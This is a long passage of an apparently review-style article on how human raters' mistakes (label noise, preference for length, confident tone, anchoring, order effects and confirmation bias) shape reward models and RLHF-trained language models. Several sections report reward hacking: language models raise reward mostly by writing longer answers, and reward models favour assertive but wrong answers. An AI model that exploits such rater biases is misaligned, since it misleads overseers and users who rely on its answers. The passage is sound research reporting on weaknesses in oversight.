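| Majority vote of three raters | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One rater's label per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
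| A wrong label wherever any of the three raters gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

When 17% of the labels were wrong, synthetic errors lowered the network's accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and human errors lowered it by about 8. The majority-vote labels produced a less accurate network than the synthetic version of the single labels, even though they contained only about half as many mistakes. Developers who estimate the effect of rater error by flipping labels at random can therefore greatly underestimate it, even if they use realistic error rates for every class.

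On a version with 100 classes, where 40% of the labels were wrong, human errors lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than synthetic ones. Some of these human errors were also debatable. For example, raters labelled pictures of a man holding a flatfish "man", when the official answer was "flatfish". On CIFAR-10N, a few training methods designed for unreliable labels almost eliminated the difference between human and synthetic errors.

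### Memorising a wrong label or repeating the error

The lower accuracy does not by itself show that the network learned the raters' mistakes as a pattern, because it may only have memorised the wrong labels one image at a time. Wei and colleagues found that networks more readily became highly confident in wrong answers to the training images when the labels came from people, but either learning the pattern or memorising the labels could cause this.

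Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, distinguished wrong labels that networks memorise from errors that they learn from other images. They trained 1,500 networks on CIFAR-10N, leaving a random 30% of the images under study out of each network's training data. For every wrong label, they could then estimate how often a network gave that answer with and without the image in its training data. If a network calls a certain deer a horse only after training on that image with that label, it has memorised the label. The error is learnable only if the network calls the deer a horse even when it has never seen the image, because it has then learned the mistake from other images.

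The usual measure of memorisation is the difference between these two probabilities. The difference is small when both are high, which means that the network learned the label without memorising it. It is also small when both are low, which means that the network failed to learn the label. A larger share of the synthetic errors than of the human errors had small differences, but the networks had often failed to learn the synthetic wrong labels. When Lim and colleagues plotted the two probabilities separately, more of the human errors appeared in the region where both were above 0.6.

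These errors formed tight groups of similar images. Raters had mostly labeled one group of deer "horse" and one group of airplanes "ship" or "bird". Lim and colleagues note that the deer look like moose, which are not among the ten classes, so it is debatable whether the raters or the original labels were wrong. The comparison also relies on how densely the points cluster in a plot, so it is better evidence that networks learn some human errors this way than of how many they learn. The image networks had no knowledge of people, but they could learn the raters' mistakes because similar pictures had misled different raters in the same way.

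Lim and colleagues then created synthetic errors of this kind by flipping every label within small groups of similar images, which put the error rate inside each group well above the one-half threshold. They compared these grouped errors with an equal number placed near the boundaries between classes, where images are hardest for a network to tell apart. When 35% of the labels were wrong, the grouped errors reduced the accuracy of the tested training methods on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 to 9 percentage points more than the boundary errors did. At a higher error rate, the difference was 14 to 30 points.

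### How well models predict human judgments

Language models contain much more information about people than image networks do. Whether that makes human errors easier for them to imitate depends partly on how well they can predict human choices, which several groups have measured.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur reads a description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far, then predicts the next one. For participants it had not seen in training, it assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choice they made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models psychologists had built for particular experiments. It also predicted choices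 better than Llama in types of experiment missing from its training data, such as tests of logical reasoning.

In one experiment, people predicted how either a human or an artificial player would act in economic games, and they did better with the human. Centaur showed the same pattern in the same task, with 64% accuracy for human players and 35% for artificial ones. Its training had fitted it to people in particular rather than simply making it better at prediction in general.

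*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tests what Centaur learned, using the four tasks where it had predicted people best. Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the psychologists' models on all four when the instructions were removed or replaced by a command always to answer "J". On two of the tasks it did so even when it saw only the list of previous choices. It may therefore rely partly on participants' habits, such as repeating or alternating answers. But its predictions were generally much worse than with the original text, so it had also used the context.

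Others object to the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system can match human answers without reaching them in a human way. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found considerable differences between Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times and those of people. These objections are serious for Centaur as psychology but matter less for rater error, which a model can learn without simulating a person. The evidence about habits matters more, because developers usually train on labels without the order in which each rater gave them, and Centaur would lose some of its advantage without that information.

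A model given a rater's earlier behaviour may be able to learn that person's tendencies. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 591 people each complete up to six of twelve decision tasks, and trained a model to use a person's behaviour in one task to predict their choices in another. When the model used behaviour in an unrelated type of task to predict choices involving risk or delay, it gave the person's actual choice a typical probability of 49%, compared with 45% for Centaur and 48% for Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model. Cross-Centaur's advantage disappeared when it wasn't given the right person's earlier choices, so it had learned something about individuals, but the improvement was small.

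Models can also learn to imitate specific mistakes. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) generated wrong answers together with the misconceptions that could explain them. Training on these examples made models better at predicting the wrong answer a student with a given misconception would choose, and at inferring the misconception from the answer. Models may also learn biases from ordinary training text. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models imitate human biases even when the text describes them as biases, so scientific papers about biased judgment may make the models more biased.

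It is less clear whether more capable models predict people better. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict how groups of people would divide between the possible answers to a question. The questions included labelling tasks and factual quizzes, where a good prediction has to include people's mistakes. A model scored 100 if it predicted the proportions exactly, and 0 if it did no better than assuming that all answers were equally popular. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, and scores correlated closely with results on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. However, training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where most people agreed but worsened them where people were divided. More reasoning before each answer did not help.

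*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a smaller study, found the opposite trend for two well-known biases. In the study, 1,648 people made decisions in conversation with a chatbot. The researchers varied how they worded the options, or which option they presented as the current arrangement, and asked language models to predict each person's choice. GPT-4.1 correctly reproduced the presence or absence of a bias in 9 of 12 cases, but the newer GPT-5 did so in only 4. *SimBench* is a much larger test, with more than 13,000 cases, so the link it found between capability and prediction deserves more weight. But the GPT-5 result suggests that this link may not hold for every bias or every new model.

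Even GPT-4.1 often exaggerated the biases it reproduced. In one problem, people chose between public transport and a car, and some first read about the environmental benefits of public transport. After a demanding conversation, reading this changed people's choices by the equivalent of a rise from 36% to 64%. In GPT-4.1's predictions, the change was equivalent to a rise from 8% to 92%. Part of the exaggeration may come from the experiment's settings, because Pilli and Nallur had the models always give their most probable answer. With this setting, a model that gives public transport a 60% probability will predict that everyone chooses it.

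## Length, formatting, fluency and confident tone

A rater can see at a glance that one answer is longer, tidier or more confident than another, but may need several minutes to check whether it is true. If raters judge quality by appearance, a reward model can learn to do the same.

### How style affects people's choices

In many preference datasets, raters choose the longer answer slightly more often than the shorter one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that they did so in 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, a collection of human judgments on long answers to open questions. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of 58% in a test sample from the dialogues that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. However, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found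 that ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

Public comparison sites provide much more data. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two AI models side by side and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. A model that writes long answers may therefore rank highly partly because of their length. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers behind LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the formula:

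P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γz).

Here β is a model's strength, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. The researchers measured style by length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. They divided each difference by the two answers' total, because 20 extra tokens (the word fragments that language models process) are far more noticeable in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one.

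Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, one extra unit on the normalised length scale raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. When the researchers left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Much of the raters' apparent preference for formatting may therefore be a preference for longer answers.

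These weights look small, but many models had similar scores, so controlling for style changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

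Grok-2-mini and GPT-4o-mini had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, but both fell well below it. Comparison sites have since extended the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features, after its researchers noticed that newer models wrote more expressively. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival site that controls for length, formatting and how long each answer takes to load.

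### Longer answers often contain more

Some voters may choose longer answers because those answers are better. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Style control cannot distinguish useful detail from padding, so it may remove credit that a model deserves. Arena acknowledges the same problem with positive tone, which may accompany better answers. Zhao and colleagues, who developed a method for removing length bias, concede that people often prefer thorough explanations with evidence to short, vague ones, and that some users explicitly ask for detail.

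Longer answers are not always more reliable. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reviews earlier research, which had mixed results. Several studies found that language models make more factual errors later in a long text, while another found that longer descriptions did not lead to more fabrication. A long answer may therefore contain both more true and more false statements than a short one.

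Statistical adjustment alone cannot show how much of the preference for longer answers is a mistake. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer an automatic judge would have preferred if both had been the same length, by fitting a statistical model to the judge's choices and setting the length difference to zero. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of AI models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had favoured length more than human voters did. But nobody wrote or compared the equal-length answers, so the adjustment also removes any real merit that comes with length.

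A better test varies the length of an answer while keeping its content the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding any facts. It also includes pairs in which the shorter answer is incomplete. A judge biased toward length will prefer the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one that judges by content will prefer it only when the shorter answer is incomplete. Claude came closest to the second pattern, choosing the complete answer 96% of the time and slightly preferring answers without padding. All five judges were AI models, but researchers could use the same pairs with people.

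In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and the lawyers chose the better answer in 66.9% of pairs. But the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers might have been responding to either quality or length. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the weaker answers to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the rewritten one had about 1,400.

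Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 comparisons between the excellent answers and the lengthened ones. They had chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but now chose it only 43.7% of the time. To interpret the change, Yang and colleagues assumed that quality adds Q percentage points to the excellent answer's chances in both versions, and that length adds L points in the original version and subtracts L in the new one:

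50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7.

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage came from their length. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 94%. The same calculation on the Bradley-Terry scale shows that a reward model would learn from these choices to add about 0.56 points to an answer for being the longer of the two, and only about 0.30 for being the excellent one.

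However, Yang and colleagues point out that the lengthened answers may have contained more useful analysis, and that rewriting may have changed their quality in other ways. In the original pairs, lawyers were no more likely to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was large. They chose the better answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in length, and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. So the lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer, and not to how much longer it was. The experiment is strong evidence that length, or something that comes with it, can outweigh the intended difference in quality even for experts, but it is weaker evidence that the lawyers were wrong.

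### Fluency and confident tone

Raters' mistakes about confident answers are easier to show, because researchers can check the facts. Psychologists have long known that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is easy to take in. Repetition can make a statement seem truer, and so can a native speaker's accent. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) review this research in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* and apply it to AI. They attribute the confusion of fluency with truth to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of particular qualities, and warn that evaluations of AI often invite this mistake. In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, nine assessed factual correctness or completeness by recording people's impressions on rating scales.

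Hosking and colleagues observed something similar in raters of AI answers. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request.

To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority and persuasion. Crowd workers then marked which answers contained factual errors. Because the instructions might have changed the answers' accuracy as well as their tone, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The following percentages leave out answers in which the model refused to help:

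| Hidden instruction | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they found at most about 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones. They had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The cautious answers had fewer errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

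The researchers' own figures are rough because the sample included only about 60 answers in each of five writing styles. They also acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. But the contrast is large, and a similar one appeared for answers that misrepresented information in the request. Raters also underestimated how repetitive assertive answers were. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors raters reported, so confidence in particular misled them about facts.

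A different group of raters gave each answer an overall score, and the scores correlated strongly with how assertive the answers seemed (0.68). Good answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. In a separate part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. A developer who trained a model on such scores would therefore reward assertiveness and only weakly discourage falsehoods. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of perceived quality. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

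More recent work suggests that asking about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The researchers then had judges rate several qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict. AI judges became better at assessing factual accuracy, but crowd-sourced evaluations did not improve significantly. This fits the results of Hosking and colleagues, whose raters missed most errors even when the form asked about facts directly. A separate question can direct raters' attention to accuracy, but they still need the time and knowledge to check it.

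### How reward models learn to favour length

Reward models can exaggerate raters' mild preference for length. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on the Anthropic dialogues and tested them on new comparisons. A model based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with raters 81% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 57% when they had chosen the shorter one. For a model based on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 81% and 48%, the second slightly worse than chance. These figures imply that the two reward models scored the longer answer higher in about 65% and 69% of pairs, although raters had chosen it in only 58%.

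Singhal and colleagues examined how this happens during training. They used WebGPT and two other datasets. One recorded which answers on the technical forum Stack Exchange had more upvotes, and the other contained synthetic preferences that involved no human raters. A reward model goes through its training data several times. After each pass except the first, the researchers recorded how much higher the model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one. They averaged these differences to measure the model's confidence in each example. A large positive average means the model confidently ranked the preferred answer higher, and a large negative one means it confidently ranked the rejected answer higher.

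Most examples had an average near zero, so the reward model had learned little about them. The researchers grouped the examples by confidence and calculated how often the preferred answer was the longer one in each group. The preferred answer was usually longer when the model confidently agreed with the label and shorter when it confidently disagreed. The model's confident predictions therefore usually favored the longer answer, whether they were right or wrong. The pattern was clearest in WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with labels from hired raters.

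The reward model for WebGPT agreed with 61.5% of labels on new comparisons, not much more than the 55.7% it would have matched by always choosing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues then discarded examples until longer and shorter answers won equally often, and trained a new reward model on the rest. It agreed with only 52.6% of labels. The smaller dataset may explain some of the decline, but the result suggests that the original model had learned little apart from length. On the Stack Exchange data, a model trained on balanced examples still reached 61.9%, so reward models can learn other features when the data make them clear enough.

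Reinforcement learning then magnified the preference. After training on the WebGPT reward, the language model's answers averaged 230 tokens, up from 100. The researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, and found that improvement at a similar length accounted for only 2% of the increase in reward. The rest came from writing longer answers. For the Stack Exchange data, improvement at a similar length accounted for 53%. Raters who chose the longer answer 56% of the time had helped produce a reward that the language model could raise almost entirely by writing more, as the earlier calculation about small biases in scores would predict.

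Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they were to a target length. In comparisons on WebGPT judged by AI models, the language model trained with this formula beat the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the one trained with the learned reward. The AI judges may themselves have favoured longer answers, so the result does not show that people would have found the answers equally good. All the experiments used a small language model from 2023, and developers have since tried to remove length bias from their reward models.

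### Which biases newer reward models keep

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested one reward model from 2023 and four recent ones, including one that led a public ranking. The length test used school mathematics problems, where extra words do not make a solution more correct. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct solution of similar length, and a padded version of the correct solution nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, with or without padding.

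They tested hedging similarly, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers on four sets of questions. The last column of the table shows how much less often each reward model then preferred the correct answer to a plainly stated wrong one.

| Reward model | Prefers correct solution | Prefers padded correct solution | Fall when a correct answer hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
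| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points |

The older model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct one when that one was padded. The newer models were biased toward concise solutions, which might be a reasonable preference, but not when the concise solution is wrong. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for length.

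The newer models do not penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers many kinds of request, their scores still tended to rise with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the older model). Longer answers may deserve higher scores on some of those requests, so the correlations alone do not establish a bias. But a developer who tested only one kind of request could easily misjudge the direction of a model's length bias.

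Hedging had a more consistent effect. All five reward models became less likely to choose a correct answer when it expressed uncertainty, by an average of 22.6 points. The drop was smallest for the older model, which was often close to guessing and so had less accuracy to lose. The reward models also generally preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. On mathematics questions, one of the Skywork models preferred the hedged version only 0.7% of the time. The main exception was the AllenAI model, which preferred hedged wrong answers 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions. Most of these reward models would train a language model to sound certain even when it was wrong.

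Fein and colleagues also looked for a less obvious preference, for the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, compared with the others, and correlated this with reward models' scores. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the styles of particular language models. Such a preference could give one company's model an advantage over another's for reasons unrelated to quality.

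These tests examined finished reward models, so they cannot show where the biases came from. Some may come from human raters' choices, and others from AI-generated training data or the language models the reward models were built on. The reversed length bias probably came from the developers' attempt to correct the original one.

### How easily models learn these errors

Of the four conditions for easy learning, surface features most clearly meet the requirement that the cause appear in the model's input, because length, lists and hedging phrases are all in the text of the answer. They are also common enough to learn, since almost every pair of answers differs in length. A model may learn even a rare feature if raters' choices follow it consistently. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a significant preference for particular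 formats.

Reward models also seem to represent length and hedging in a much simpler form than some other biases. Fein and colleagues measured the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on padded solutions and on concise ones, then removed that one component from the model's activity before it calculated a score. The AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with almost no change on concise ones. The same method reduced the average penalty for hedging to about zero. It did not work for the tendency to agree with users, and the researchers did not expect it to work for preferences between different models' styles.

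Consistent direction is the hardest requirement for length bias to meet, because tastes differ and extra words do not always improve an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A reward model can learn this pattern too, but the bias is then strongest among short answers, where extra words are most likely to add something useful.

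Confident tone affects judgments of fact more consistently, and the resulting mistakes are less open to debate. If raters miss most of the errors in assertive answers, a reward model can predict their choices better by giving some credit for assertiveness, even if it could check every fact itself. A more capable reward model may rely less on tone where raters can recognise the truth, but where they can't, tone will still help it predict their choices and better knowledge of the facts will not.

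## Anchoring, order effects and prior beliefs

Some rater errors depend on what the rater saw or believed before judging an answer, rather than on features of the answer such as length and tone. The same person might therefore label the same answer differently in other circumstances. Whether a model learns such an error depends largely on whether the training data contains evidence of those circumstances.

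### Four biases in one example

Suppose a rater scores the accuracy of a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10, and a careful check would justify a 4. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first value or option a person sees. If the form already shows an 8, the rater may adjust it downwards but stop at 6. An order effect occurs when a judgment depends on an item's place in a sequence. The rater may give the same answer a 6 because the previous three answers were much worse. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and neglect evidence against it. A rater who knows that the 8 came from an AI system may enter 8 without checking. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. A rater who already trusts the chatbot may look up the facts, notice the pages that support the answer and overlook the one that contradicts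 it.

Each of these biases appears in the data only as a score that is too high. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time: the suggested number, the earlier items, the stated source of the suggestion, or the rater's initial beliefs.

### Suggested labels

To save time, developers sometimes have a language model propose labels and ask people to review them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much these proposals influence reviewers. They recruited 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community discussions. In the main experiment, workers could assign any of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to each of 200 excerpts from discussions about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw a list of GPT-4's labels, with or without a note that AI had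 produced them, and others saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form.

Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the form presented them. Telling workers that the labels came from AI made little difference, which suggests anchoring more than automation bias, although workers who weren't told may have guessed the source.

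The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude from the labels. In the unaided labels, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination, appearing in 4 excerpts. When workers saw GPT-4's list, this motive appeared in 19 excerpts and tied for second most common.

Workers who saw suggestions took at least as long as the others and failed simple comprehension checks about as often, so they were not just clicking through. But they reported more confidence in their answers, so a rater's own confidence is a poor guide to whether a suggestion has influenced them.

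The experiment shows influence but not how much of that influence was error, because the themes were open to interpretation and there was no expert standard. GPT-4 may sometimes have noticed themes that the unaided workers missed. Schroeder and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on reviewed labels needs reason to think the model's reading is better than people's, which is hard to establish for a subjective task.

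An earlier German study seems more reassuring. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students label tweets as supporting, opposing, merely mentioning or being unrelated to the government's pandemic measures. One group worked unaided. A second saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets, and a third saw suggestions from a model that also learned from each student's own labels. The researchers mixed 60 of the expert-labelled tweets into the task as a test. The unaided students got 71% right, the second group 91% and the third 83%.

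The students in the second group rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions. They rejected them as often in the second round as in the first, so they did not come to trust the model more over time. Many of the rejected suggestions were plainly wrong. For example, the model treated a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit as a comment on government policy, apparently because the tweet contained the word "measures".

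The accuracy figures, however, are little evidence of whether the students could resist bad suggestions. On the 60 test tweets, 97% of the second group's suggestions were correct, probably because the model had trained on most of those tweets. A student who accepted every suggestion would have beaten the group's actual score. The model was right only about 68% of the time on tweets it had not seen, but the students' other tweets had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many wrong suggestions they accepted. Beck and colleagues also excluded a student who had accepted almost every suggestion in less than a second each, which was sensible for the dataset but removed the clearest case of automation bias.

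The two tasks also differed. The German students chose among four defined categories, and the model's mistakes were often obvious. The American workers had 20 overlapping themes, and all five workers agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they had no suggestions. An anchor probably influences people most when they have no firm answer of their own.

Expertise does not necessarily protect against anchoring. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. After correcting for chance, the experts' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 44% when they worked alone and 72% when they saw its suggestions. Agreement rose for all four, and they worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions. The suggestions may also have led them to overlook topics. In an earlier stage, two experts who started from GPT-4's list of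 topics settled on 12, while two who started without a list settled on 27. The final list that all four agreed on included "policing and surveillance", which GPT-4 had missed.

### The order of items and answers

Even without a suggestion, raters can compare an item with those they have already seen. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers scored five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores were closer together at the beginning of the sequence than at the end. The two worst items received lower scores when they came later, and the best received slightly higher ones. The workers may have avoided extreme scores until they knew the range of quality.

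Raters sometimes notice order effects in their own scoring. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a rater who had just scored several highly subjective texts reported becoming more sensitive to objectivity and giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores. The order and layout of questions can also affect labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites earlier research in which raters marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive when both questions were on one screen, compared with 39.3% and 33.8% in another arrangement.

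In a preference comparison, the order of the two answers can affect which one the rater chooses. A standard reward model scores each answer separately, without information about which one the rater saw first. Suppose that answer A is better by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale, and that raters add half a point to whichever answer comes first. They will choose A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. If the interface shuffles the answers, the bias favours neither one but slightly weakens the signal. Raters then choose A 72% of the time overall, and the reward model estimates A's advantage at 0.94 points instead of 1.

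The result is different if position depends on content. If the interface always shows a newer model's answer first, that answer gets the extra half point every time. The reward model can then learn to reward whatever is distinctive about the newer model's style, even though it has no information about position. The same applies to the order in which raters see items. The Estonian raters each saw the texts in a different random order, so any order effects would appear as disagreement between them. If they had all seen the same order, the effects would have shifted their ratings of the same texts, producing shared errors.

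There is more evidence of position bias in AI judges than in people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges, the judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped. They chose the first answer in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second answer in both orders in 4.2%. Not every judge favors the first answer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer more than 60% of the time.

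In the same data, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. This is only weak evidence that they have no position bias, because the researchers randomised the positions and may have done so after people voted. In that case, the split would be about even regardless of any bias.

Reward models can also have position biases when the text they score includes items in a particular order. Fein and colleagues gave reward models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct answer between options A and D. All the models they tested favoured some positions over others, with deviations of 2% to 28%. These tests don't show whether the preference came from human labels or from the underlying language models.

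### What raters believe before they check

A rater who knows that a model is usually right has a reason to trust its next answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how expecting a model to be right affects people trying to catch its mistakes.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made an initial guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The model's own answers, which the researchers had obtained beforehand, were correct on three of each person's four questions.

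The conversations raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but participants would have reached 75% by always adopting the model's answer. The average probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose less when that answer was wrong, so the conversations did provide some useful warning.

Half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer. This made them less inclined to follow the model's own answer, and they were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement on questions the model got wrong is plausible, because considering the opposite view is an established way to reduce confirmation bias. But it comes from an exploratory analysis and concerns only a quarter of the questions.

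Participants overcame a wrong answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, GPT-3.5 argued for the correct answer, contradicting the answer it had given the researchers. In 40 others, participants found contradictions in its replies, worked out the correct answer from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

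The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and revised their estimate. Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and revised it again. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to research.

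Participants with the research suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%. Neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers. After their research, both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even on questions where it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, and it persisted among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

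Some increase in confidence is reasonable after a search that finds no problem. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 40% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, then finding no problem should raise confidence in an answer from 75% to 83%. But a search that exposes a mistake should reduce confidence to zero, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. If searches never exposed mistakes, confidence should stay the same. The participants' average rose instead. They may have overestimated how likely a search was to reveal a mistake, or treated support for one of GPT-4's minor claims as support for its conclusion.

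The participants' own explanations suggest both. In a shorter version of the paper with the same title (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), one participant reported finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and so concluded it was correct. Another had not understood the legal question well and sided with the AI because it was usually right, which is closer to automation bias. Experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for research on the twelve questions it had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggestions would be likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

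Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. But their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, while the scores of participants who saw GPT-4's answers were much closer together. The two groups may therefore have made different errors despite their similar averages, since people who follow the same AI answer share its mistakes, while people who work alone tend to make some of their own.

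Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. The tasks were exam questions on many subjects and questions about long stories. On the exam questions, conversations that led to a correct answer were shorter. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in these conversations, compared with 5.6 in those that led to an incorrect answer. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. The story questions did not show this pattern.

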